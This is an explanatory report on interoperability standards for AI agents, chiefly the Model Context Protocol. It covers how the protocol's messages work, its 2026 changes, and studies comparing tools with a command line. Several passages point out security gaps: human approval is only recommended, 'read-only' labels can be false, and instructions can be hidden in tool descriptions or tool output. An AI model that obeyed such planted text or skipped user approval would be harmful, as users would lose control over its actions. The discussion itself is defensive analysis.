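# Interoperability standards and what AI agents can do: their effect on capability, risk and safety policy

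## What is an interoperability standard, and which ones do AI agents use?

An interoperability standard is a shared specification that lets separately built systems work together. For example, a web browser from one company can show a page from another company's server because both follow the same published rules. Since late 2024, software companies have been writing such standards for AI agents. Some specify how an agent connects to a calendar or a database. Others cover how one agent hands work to another, how an agent pays for a purchase, or how to store a model in a file so that other people's programs can load it. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in November 2024.

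### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If asked to file an expense claim, it can write the claim but can't submit it. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with some way of acting on the world. The software gives the model a task and a list of functions it may call. The model's output can include a request to call one of them, with the necessary details. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This continues until the task is done or the agent needs something from the user.

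Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates this loop with an expense claim. Claude transcribes each photographed receipt, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill over the nightly cap, Claude might ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. The post divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment they run in. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines the harness as the software around the model: the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the code that manages what the model sees at each step. Researchers often call this a scaffold.

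Tools are functions an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. Without them, as Anthropic puts it, Claude can read a receipt but can't file it. Permissions limit what an agent can do with its tools. In Anthropic's apps, a user can always allow an action, require approval each time, or block it. For example, an agent might be free to read a calendar but have to ask before sending an invitation.

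An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates the action space from autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured the agent, and from the ability to pursue complex goals, which depends largely on the model and its memory. However capable its model is, ChatGPT can't open a user's Google Drive unless the user enables a Drive tool, supplies a browser tool and a login, or supplies a tool for running code and the right credentials.

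### Protocols, file formats and programming interfaces

Most standards that agents use take one of three forms. A protocol sets the form and order of messages between running systems. A file format sets the layout of data in a file, so one program can open what another saved. A programming interface, or API, lists the requests a program accepts from other programs and the replies it returns. An API starts out as one company's product documentation and becomes a standard when other companies' products accept the same requests.

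A formal standard is one that a recognised standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has adopted under set procedures. A de facto standard is one that became standard through wide use. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, point out that "protocol" and "standard" are hard to separate in practice, because a protocol often becomes the standard through wide adoption. One example is OpenAI's Responses API, which programmers use to call OpenAI's models. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that maintains most internet protocols, already calls the Responses API a de facto standard.

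MCP is also a de facto standard. Anthropic wrote it, competitors including OpenAI adopted it, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. No law requires anyone to use it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute its success to soft power and network effects, in which each new user makes the standard more valuable to the others. MCP is still formally maintained, with dated versions, the latest from 28 July 2026. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol Blog announced that new versions will come out every March and September, with a freeze on changes before each release.

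### The arithmetic of connectors

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) argued for a shared protocol because every new data source needed its own custom implementation. If 10 AI applications each need to use the same 200 tools and there is no standard, developers have to write a connector for every pair, or as many as 10 × 200 = 2,000. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210 implementations.

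The saving grows with the number of applications and tools. An eleventh application would need up to 200 new connectors without a shared protocol, but only one implementation with it. The saving depends on several applications using the same tools, because connecting a single application to 200 tools requires 201 implementations with a protocol and 200 connectors without one. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, call the need for a separate connector between each application and each tool the N × M integration problem. The problem is older than AI agents. The specification published by the Model Context Protocol project credits the Language Server Protocol, which did the same job for code editors and programming languages.

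Connecting agents to each other can also require many separate integrations. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in finance and supply chains who had to write new integration code for each pairing of agents from different frameworks.

A connector is only part of what makes a tool usable. Each of the 200 tools still has to be secured, and a protocol doesn't do that. Xiong and colleagues think exposing a capability is easy to standardise but trust is not, because community-built MCP servers (the programs that offer tools) vary in quality, as do the permission systems around them. A shared protocol also means that one carelessly built tool can reach all ten applications, whereas a carelessly built custom connector would have reached only one.

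The model also has to use the tool well. Xiong and colleagues imagine an agent that logs a financial risk. Its request follows the protocol, but it has written a sentence where the receiving system expects one of a fixed set of categories. Extra tools can also make an agent less successful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

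Connectors are also getting easier to build. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. If a coding agent can write a custom connector in an afternoon, building 2,000 of them seems less daunting than it did in 2024, although someone still has to maintain them. An agent that can operate a web browser may also be able to reach a service that has no connector.

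### The layers

MCP covers only the link between an agent and its tools. Other standards cover other links, and most of them complement MCP more than they compete with it.

| Layer | What the standard specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | How an application finds and calls tools and data sources | MCP |
| Agent to agent | How one agent finds another and gives it a task | Agent2Agent (A2A) |
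| Instructions and skills | How a project or company writes down working methods for agents | AGENTS.md, Agent Skills |
| Payments | How an agent proves that a user authorised a purchase | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) |
| Model files | How a file stores a trained model | safetensors, GGUF, ONNX |
| Model serving | How a program sends requests to a model and reads the replies | Open Responses |

Google introduced A2A in April 2025, and it joined MCP at the AAIF in August 2026. An agent that uses A2A publishes a description of what it can do, which other agents read before delegating tasks to it. AGENTS.md, another AAIF project, is a plain text file that describes a software project's conventions for agents working on it. Agent Skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. They began as a Claude feature, which Anthropic then made an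 "open standard". The programmer Simon Willison took that to mean the specification is now in a separate public repository.

Payments are the least settled layer. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for login standards, which will review and further develop it. AP2 builds on A2A, MCP and a shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* acknowledges that no single protocol yet covers a full purchase across the web.

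The last two rows concern the model itself. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that Safetensors was created because the older files people used to share models could run malicious code on the computer that opened them. GGUF is popular for running models on personal computers, and ONNX for moving them between software frameworks. Open Responses builds on OpenAI's Responses API to provide a common way to call models from many providers, so developers can swap models with little rewriting. Standards like these affect who can run a model, and where, more than what an agent can reach once it's running.

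### The hypothesis

There are two claims to test about how standards affect deployed agents when the model's trained parameters stay fixed. The first is that a shared standard expands the set of actions available to the agents people actually build on that model. The second is that it shortens the time between one person writing a tool and a great many agents using it. The fair comparison is with agents that use custom connectors or click through websites, not with agents that have no tools.

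The hypothesis would gain support if the same model began to complete new kinds of task soon after somebody published a tool for them, if new tools appeared in many companies' products within weeks, or if the spread of a capability followed the adoption of a standard more closely than the release of new models. It would be seriously weakened if agents with only a browser and a command line did just as well, if vendors would have shipped the same integrations at about the same time without a standard, or if nearly all the gains arrived with new models.

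There is some evidence for one precondition, that the software around a fixed model (its harness) makes a real difference to performance. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. The scores of six leading models under the standardised harness spanned only 4.9 points. The researchers argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when models are of similar strength. They say an experiment that varied both and compared the effects on the score could prove them wrong.

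*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes close to running that experiment, and its results suggest the opposite. It tested three models under three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. (Task difficulty explained 32%.) The harness mostly affected token use. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in investment banking work, where the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time.

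The harness also seems to matter less with better models. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a full-featured harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. Upgrading the model can raise scores a lot. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), one harness rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Results vary by test, though. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different harnesses, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The figure was 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on a test of web browsing, with wide uncertainty around the second.

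These results are evidence against the loose claim that surrounding software explains most of what agents achieve, at least in coding. They are weaker evidence about standards, because the coding harnesses compared all let the model read files, edit them and run commands. The studies therefore measure how well an agent works within roughly the same action space, while the hypothesis is about which actions are available to it. For example, an agent with no access to a hospital's booking system can't book appointments there, however well its harness manages context.

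That edge is easy to miss when people evaluate only models. A typical leaderboard gives each model one score and credits the model with all of it. Testers also choose the benchmark's tools in advance, so the score can't reflect a tool published the following month. Anthropic observes that most policy discussion also centres on the model, which it considers understandable because core capabilities come from the model. Leaving out tools matters for risk because, as Stein argues, the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency can lead to harm.

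Stein instead studied the tools, collecting 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. Models also improved a lot over that period, so the trend can't show how much of the rise came from MCP and how much from better models. One small case in the data is more telling. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024, ten days after MCP came out. Anthropic added a built-in calendar tool to its own app in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. So for several months, anyone willing to install the unofficial tool could have an agent that managed a calendar, without needing a new model. But the dates alone can't show whether someone would have written a similar connector that winter without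 MCP.

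## How does the Model Context Protocol connect an agent to its tools?

MCP standardises the messages between an AI application and the program that carries out an agent's actions. It works alongside function calling, an older technique that handles the exchange between the application and the model.

### Plug-ins and function calling

OpenAI launched plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023. A developer published a description of a web service, and ChatGPT used it to send requests to the service during a conversation. A travel company's plug-in could search for flights, for example. But plug-ins were a feature of one company's app, and OpenAI retired them in 2024.

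In June 2023, OpenAI also introduced function calling for programmers, and other model developers released their own versions. Each function that the application offers the model has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. If the model picks a function, it produces structured data, such as the name `create_event` and a start time, instead of a sentence. According to AI Engineer, a site for developers, the model only proposes the call, and the application can refuse it.

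With function calling alone, each application's developer still has to write the code behind `create_event`. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) moves that code into a separate program, the server, which any compatible application can use. The application converts the server's tool descriptions into the format its model requires. The model never handles an MCP message itself, so the same calendar server can work with either Claude or GPT. A program can also use MCP without a model, for example to call the same tool every morning.

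### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the AI application, such as a chat app or a code editor, is the host. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. A host connected to separate servers for a calendar, a database and a folder of files therefore runs three clients. Servers can run on the user's computer or be reached over the internet.

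The first design principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should be extremely easy to build. Hosts do the harder work of keeping the conversation, controlling which connections are allowed, handling user consent and combining information from different servers. A server shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. For example, a calendar server needs the date and guests of a meeting, but not the user's message explaining why they want to see a lawyer.

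This division makes it easy to publish tools, but it also makes an agent's safety depend heavily on its host. The isolation between servers is also incomplete, because the model receives whatever the host puts in its input and can copy something from one server's reply into a request to another.

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) lets servers offer resources and prompts as well as tools. Resources are data that the user or the model can use, and prompts are ready-made templates for users. A calendar server might offer a tool that creates events, a resource listing the office's holidays, and a prompt for planning the week.

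### Booking a meeting

Suppose a user types, "Find half an hour with Priya on Thursday afternoon and book it." The tool names below are invented, and the messages are shortened.

The user makes the first decision before the conversation starts, by connecting the calendar server and, if it requires a login, logging in. At work, an administrator might do this instead. The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tools:

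```json
{"tools": [
  {"name": "find_free_slots",
   "description": "Lists times when everyone is free",
   "inputSchema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "people": {"type": "array"},
       "date": {"type": "string"},
       "minutes": {"type": "integer"}},
     "required": ["people", "date", "minutes"]},
   "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}},
  {"name": "create_event",
   "description": "Creates an event and invites guests",
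   "inputSchema": {...}}
]}
```

The server's developer decides what goes in this list. The description explains to the model what the tool is for. The input schema sets out what information a call must contain and in what form. It uses JSON Schema, a common notation for describing data.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, allows the list of tools to depend on the user's permissions. Someone with read-only access might receive only `find_free_slots`. The list can also change over time. If the developer adds `cancel_event` next week, connected applications can pick it up when they next fetch the list, without a new version of the application or a new model. This is how a shared standard could make a new capability spread quickly.

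The host decides which tools to show the model. It may have to resolve name clashes, because two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. It then adds the chosen tools to the model's input, along with the user's message.

The model decides which tool to use and fills in the details. It has to work out that "Thursday" means 10 December and find Priya's address. The input schema can catch a missing date, but not a wrong one. The client sends the request to the server:

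```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "find_free_slots",
   "arguments": {
     "people": ["priya@example.com"],
     "date": "2026-12-10",
     "minutes": 30}}}
```

Before the client sends it, the host decides whether to ask for the user's approval. It might not bother for a simple lookup. The server then decides whether to carry out the request. It checks the inputs and the user's access, looks at the calendars and replies:

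```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{
   "type": "text",
   "text": "Free: 14:00-14:30, 16:00-17:00"}],
 "isError": false}
```

The host adds this result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model chooses 14:00 and requests `create_event`. This action affects another person, so a carefully designed host shows the user the time and the guest and lets the user decide whether to go ahead. The second call has the same form as the first, and MCP defines no field to record a person's approval, so the call doesn't show the server whether the user approved the action or the host skipped that step.

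Sometimes the server needs more information. If the user has a work calendar and a personal one, the server can return an `input_required` result with a question. The host shows the question to the user, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. The server then creates the event and returns a confirmation.

Calls can also fail. If the call had specified last Thursday, the server could have returned `isError` set to true and an explanation that the date has passed. Clients should pass such errors to the model, which can often correct the call and try again. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a different kind of error, which the model is less likely to fix. A tool's usefulness therefore depends partly on how well its developer writes descriptions and error messages.

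### What changed in July 2026

The July 2026 version of MCP is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A user booking a meeting would notice little difference, but a lot changed for the people who run servers.

The biggest change is that the core of the protocol is now stateless, meaning each request contains everything the server needs to process it. In the previous version, the client and server started with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and a set of features. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request.

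Sessions caused trouble for busy services, which run copies of the same server on many machines. If the handshake reached one machine and the next request reached another, the second machine might have no record of the session. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, operators had to send all of a session's requests to the same machine or keep a shared store of sessions. Now any machine can answer any request. In an example from the foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a client that once had to open a connection before searching documents can send the search straight away.

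Some tasks still require information to be kept between calls. For instance, a shopping server can give a basket an ID, which the model passes back each time it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol Blog reports that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the ID. However, the model has to pass the ID back correctly each time. The server should also check the user's access on every call, so that knowing a basket's ID isn't enough to open it.

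Requests over the web now also name the tool in a header, which network equipment can read without opening the rest of the message. A company could use this to let `find_free_slots` through and block `create_event`. Tool lists now come with an expiry time, so clients don't have to keep fetching them. Servers should also list the tools in the same order each time, so that model providers can more easily reuse earlier processing for the unchanged part of the input.

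The new design also makes it easier for servers to ask users questions. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said the company's server couldn't easily ask for confirmation because it already ran without sessions. With the July version, the server can check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

A dropped connection can cause an agent to repeat an action. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must send the request again as a new one, according to the Model Context Protocol project's list of changes (2026). If the request was to create a meeting and the server had already done so, the user could end up with two.

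The July version also set up a formal framework for extensions, which are optional features with their own names and versions. One, called Tasks, handles long-running work by letting the client check back later. Another, MCP Apps, puts interactive programs inside the AI application. Extensions make it easier to add features because developers who don't need them can ignore them, but two products can both support MCP and still not work together fully. For example, under a draft extension for file transfers, when a client doesn't support the extension, the server should leave out any tool that depends on it or offer an alternative, such as one that accepts a link.

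The rules on authorisation became stricter. MCP uses OAuth, the technology behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. After the user agrees, a login service gives the client a token to present to the MCP server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to specify which server a token is for, and servers to reject tokens meant for any other server. Since July, clients must also check which login service sent a response if the response names one. They can't reuse credentials from one login service with another. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that the connections between clients, servers and login services may span several organisations, which creates more chances for a client to send credentials to the wrong place.

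Tokens can also limit what an agent may do. A user could let it read a calendar at first, and grant permission to create events only when a task requires it. But authorisation as a whole is optional in MCP. These rules also don't cover servers that exchange messages with the host directly on the user's computer, which get their credentials from that computer. (The project is also replacing the usual method by which clients register with login services.)

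Finally, a new deprecation policy makes upgrades easier to plan. Maintainers must wait at least twelve months after marking a feature for removal before they remove it. Sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model, has been marked for removal. Regular releases come out in March and September, so Sampling could be removed in September 2027 at the earliest. The policy came too late to apply to sessions, which the July version removed outright.

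### What the safety wording requires

The specification uses "MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY" in a formal sense common in internet standards. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks something optional. The words have these meanings only in capitals.

| Subject | MUST | SHOULD | Left to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of tool calls | No general requirement | A person can refuse any call; clients ask before sensitive actions and show the inputs | How to ask, and what counts as sensitive |
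| Tool annotations | Clients treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | | Which servers to trust |
| Server security | Servers check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up outputs | | How to do each of these |
| Authorisation over the web, where used | Servers accept only tokens meant for them | Clients request only the permissions they need | Whether to use authorisation at all |
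| Records | | Clients log tool use | What to log, and for how long |

Human approval is therefore a recommendation, even though the sentence recommending it contains the word "always". The same page leaves the design of the user interface entirely to developers. An application that creates events without asking anyone can still comply with MCP if its developer has a good reason.

The consent rule in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview from November 2025 is less strict than it first seems. It reads that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, and the page gives the word formal force only in capitals. The overview also acknowledges that MCP can't enforce principles like this one itself. A policymaker who read only the quoted line could easily conclude, wrongly, that MCP guarantees consent.

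Formal requirements for consent cover narrower cases. Some servers act as proxies, passing a client's requests on to another company's service. The Model Context Protocol security guidance requires these servers to get the user's consent for each client. Under a Model Context Protocol proposal on one-click installation of local servers, the client MUST show the user the exact command it will run and get explicit approval before installing anything. Both rules apply when the user sets up a connection, not each time the agent acts.

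I expect nobody would want to approve every action. An agent that looks up 300 calendar entries would need 300 approvals, and a user who has to click that often will probably stop reading the requests. Other agents work overnight, when nobody is there to ask. Under the draft extension for file transfers, the host gets the user's approval before sending a file, but if no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the transfer can go ahead.

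A general SHOULD does not distinguish between reading a calendar and deleting a database. The specification could instead require approval for a short list of dangerous actions, such as deleting data or spending money. To apply that rule, though, a host would have to identify which tools perform those actions, and often its only evidence is the server's own description.

### Why a "read-only" label proves nothing

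Servers can describe their tools' behaviour with optional labels called annotations. Four of these are yes-or-no hints, with cautious assumptions for any that are missing:

| Hint | Question | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
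| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

A host could use these hints to skip approval for a read-only tool, or to decide whether to retry a call after the connection drops. In the calendar example, `create_event` has no annotations, so a host that follows the defaults would treat it as potentially destructive and ask first.

But the developer who writes the label also writes the code. A server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete every event in the calendar. The host receives the label, but nothing in MCP checks it against what the code does. According to a post on annotations by the Model Context Protocol project (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when reviewing the original proposal. He wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore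 annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the final rule is that clients must distrust the hints by default but can decide how much weight to give them based on what they know about the server.

An untrusted hint can still be useful if it makes the host more cautious. When an unknown server labels a tool destructive, the host loses little by showing a warning. Trusting a read-only label is riskier, because the host would skip the check that might have shown the label was false.

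Names aren't reliable evidence either, because clients and servers report their own names and the protocol doesn't verify them (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). A stranger can name a server "Google Calendar". The formal rule on distrusting annotations also doesn't mention a tool's ordinary description, although the model reads that text and a malicious developer could hide instructions in it.

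Hints are more useful when the host has a reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own servers could let agents use read-only tools freely and require approval for the rest. But the Model Context Protocol post reports that most clients trust any server the user has installed. Many servers provide no annotations, and as of March 2026 no client showed them in its approval prompts. The post describes GitHub's read-only mode as the closest thing to this in real use, and about 17% of users turn it on.

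Even an accurate hint describes only one tool. `find_free_slots` may change nothing, but if it returns event titles, text written by strangers can enter the model's input. How much that matters depends on whether the agent can also send email. In March, five proposals for new or related annotations were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data.

The maintainers advise developers to rely on stronger controls for guarantees, such as limits on network access or a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which code can do little damage. Permissions can also provide a guarantee. If a user gives an unofficial calendar server a read-only Google token, Google will refuse any attempt to delete an event, no matter how the server has labelled its tools.

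## Do shared tool protocols make agents more capable, and what spreads first?

A calendar tool can make agents more capable in three ways. It might make an agent better at something it could already do, such as suggesting a meeting time from a pasted list of appointments. It might let the agent do something new, such as sending the invitation. And if the tool follows a shared protocol, thousands of other people's agents could have the same ability a week later. People who say that MCP makes agents more capable often mean all three, but the evidence is weakest for the claim that it makes agents better at what they could already do.

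### An early test in which tools made models worse

*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 4, on 25 existing sets of test questions, with and without 30 sets of MCP tools for looking things up. Scores fell by 9.5% on average when the models used the tools. The drop was 1.4% on everyday knowledge, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on short programming tasks. Some scores rose, including GPT-4's on one set of maths problems, which went from 39% to 65%.

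The models also had to process between 3.25 times (GPT-4) and 236.5 times (Claude 4) as much input. Both figures came from the same knowledge questions, so the increase depended a great deal on how each model used the tools.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, both because the models are old and because the test questions rarely required a tool. The researchers added an instruction to use MCP anyway, and analysed only the runs in which the model followed it. They therefore measured how models perform when told to use a tool they probably don't need, such as web search during a logic puzzle.

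The study also included 160 prompts that did require outside information, such as the current weather. It recorded whether the model called a suitable tool for these, but not whether its answer was right. GPT-4 called one on 10% of the prompts at first and on 34% after a second turn of conversation, while Llama 4 always did. The study therefore doesn't compare answers with and without tools on questions that the model can't answer alone, where tools should help most.

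### How tool descriptions use up the context window

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Tool descriptions share the window with the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model retains nothing between requests, so the application must resend the descriptions each time. GitHub's MCP server offers 44 tools, so an application that always sends the full list will send all 44 descriptions 20 times over a task with 20 exchanges.

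In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of just over 50 tools take up about 72,000 tokens. With other setup text, the total is 77,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window before the agent starts work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose MCP tools used 40% of the available space at startup. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the cost of resending the tool definitions but doesn't free any space in the window.

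Many applications now use tool search instead, which gives the model one tool for finding others. To create a calendar event, for example, the model searches for a suitable tool, the application adds a few matching descriptions to the input, and the model picks one. In Anthropic's example, this cut the space used from 77,000 tokens to about 8,700. It also improved accuracy in the company's internal tests with large sets of tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5, which gained less because it already handled long lists better.

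*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found versions of tool search in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent Hermes. Hermes switches to tool search when tool descriptions would fill more than 10% of the context window. Claude Code uses it by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although older models and some deployments still load every description. The highest figures for context use therefore apply to applications that send every description every time, which MCP doesn't require.

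Some software has too many functions to turn each one into a tool. PFC, a program that simulates materials as collections of particles, has thousands of commands, and they change between versions. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes an MCP server that gives the agent two tools for searching the manual. Much like a human modeller, the agent looks up a command, writes it and sends it to the program, which accepts or rejects it.

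Code execution saves space differently. With direct tool calls, the model receives each tool's output before deciding on the next call. With code execution, an agent that has to calculate an average from a file of several gigabytes can write a short program that reads the file, calculates the average and returns only the answer. The program can call MCP tools as it runs, so code execution is another way to use the protocol.

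Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared the two methods on 34 tasks, using ten MCP servers and three older GPT models. Code execution took fewer tokens, less time on average and far fewer turns. Three copies of GPT-4o judged the quality of the work, which was similar in most cases. Code execution did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, typically because the program had left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have dealt with when it came up. It suited calculations and tasks with many independent parts. Direct calls suited work like summarising discussions on Reddit, where what the agent reads affects what it should look for next. (Code execution also creates new security problems, because text from a tool can influence the code that the agent writes and runs.)

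A larger coding experiment suggests that these savings don't depend on those particular models. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models 65 software bugs to fix. They presented similar abilities in six ways and ran each combination ten times, for 11,700 runs. The presentation hardly affected the share of bugs fixed, but agents that wrote Python code used 56.3% fewer tokens than agents that typed commands one at a time.

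Simple, clearly defined tools also made success more consistent. For the weakest model, the chance of fixing a bug in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, while the stronger models gained less.

### Can a command line replace MCP?

Many agents can use a command line, where they run other programs by typing commands. They can manage a project on GitHub with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, or contact a web service with `curl`, which sends requests over the internet. Models' training data included huge numbers of these commands, so they don't need a long description of each one. This raises the question of why anyone would need MCP.

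*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one task on GitHub. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a fix, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The study used seven harnesses and five models, and checked the result on GitHub rather than relying on the agent's own account. Two of the harnesses can't use MCP, and both completed all four of their runs, so MCP wasn't necessary for this task. One of the two later failed once in twelve further attempts.

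MCP's effect on token use varied widely. In 13 pairs of runs with the same harness and model, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Reliability was the same, with three of nineteen runs failing on each interface. The choice of harness affected token use much more. The typical successful run used about 20 times as many tokens in the harness that used the most as in the one that used the fewest.

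Part of MCP's token overhead came from how the harness delivered the tool descriptions. Hermes, which fetched them when needed, used about a third as many tokens as the four harnesses that sent the full list. But the comparison is between four runs of Hermes and twelve of the others, and the harnesses differ in many other ways.

In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) isolated the effect of the interface more carefully by giving six models the same actions, either as MCP tools or as typed commands, in simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Neither interface was better overall. One mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, scored 20.1% on household tasks with MCP and 56.7% with commands, but on shopping it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest model they tested, the gap never exceeded 3.8 points.

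MCP did much worse in a study of office work by researchers at the software company ServiceNow. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, set 729 tasks on three business platforms, with four leading models from early 2026. Agents with a command line completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents with off-the-shelf MCP tools completed 33% to 39%. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much this varied by platform:

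| Platform | Number of MCP tools | Success with MCP tools | Success with a browser | Success with a command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 18.5% | 69.4% | 77.0% |
| GitLab | 81 | 47.9% | 81.4% | 71.3% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 62.8% | 72.5% | 70.0% |

The MCP agents did best on ERPNext, the platform with the fewest tools. Its seven general tools could create, read, update or delete any type of record, while most of ServiceNow's 83 tools did one narrow job each. When asked to order an iPad, an agent with the ServiceNow tools found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead.

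Bechard and colleagues attribute the gap to the selection of tools rather than the protocol. Giving an agent a single general tool that could send any request to the platform closed nearly the whole gap, and an MCP server could offer such a tool. They also used open-source servers without modifying them, so a more complete server would probably have done better.

The command-line agents also depended on older shared standards. On ServiceNow, 97.3% of one model's commands used `curl` to contact the platform's web API. The command line would have been much less useful without an API, or with one that worked in an undocumented way. Terminal agents failed every task that required acting as another ServiceNow user, which takes two clicks in a browser. The objection therefore counts against the claim that agents need MCP, but it supports the broader idea that common interfaces affect what agents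 can do.

A command line also isn't available everywhere. Someone using a chat app on a phone can connect a remote MCP server by logging in, without giving the model a computer to run commands on. Even where a command line is available, narrow tools can be an advantage because a company can allow or block each one separately. That's harder with a command line, or with one general tool that can send any request, unless the service itself limits what the agent's login can do. The change that made Bechard and colleagues' MCP agents more capable would also have made them harder to restrict.

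Unlike the coding harnesses compared earlier, these agents had different action spaces. With the model held fixed, their success rates differed by 35 to 40 points. This is good evidence that tools can matter a great deal, although the better tools here did not come through MCP.

### What 177,436 tools add to the action space

The best source on how many new actions people have made available to agents is Stein's dataset of public MCP tools, since test scores don't measure this. Stein collected 73,338 candidates by searching GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from another user, and by adding servers from Smithery, an online registry. Stein then removed duplicates and unstarred projects, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.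 The main distribution sites for JavaScript and Python packages had monthly download figures for 3,854 of these servers.

In the study, perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. The study separately classifies tools as narrow if they work with one service, or general-purpose if they can operate a browser or a whole computer.

| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
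|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from companies' official servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
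| New servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

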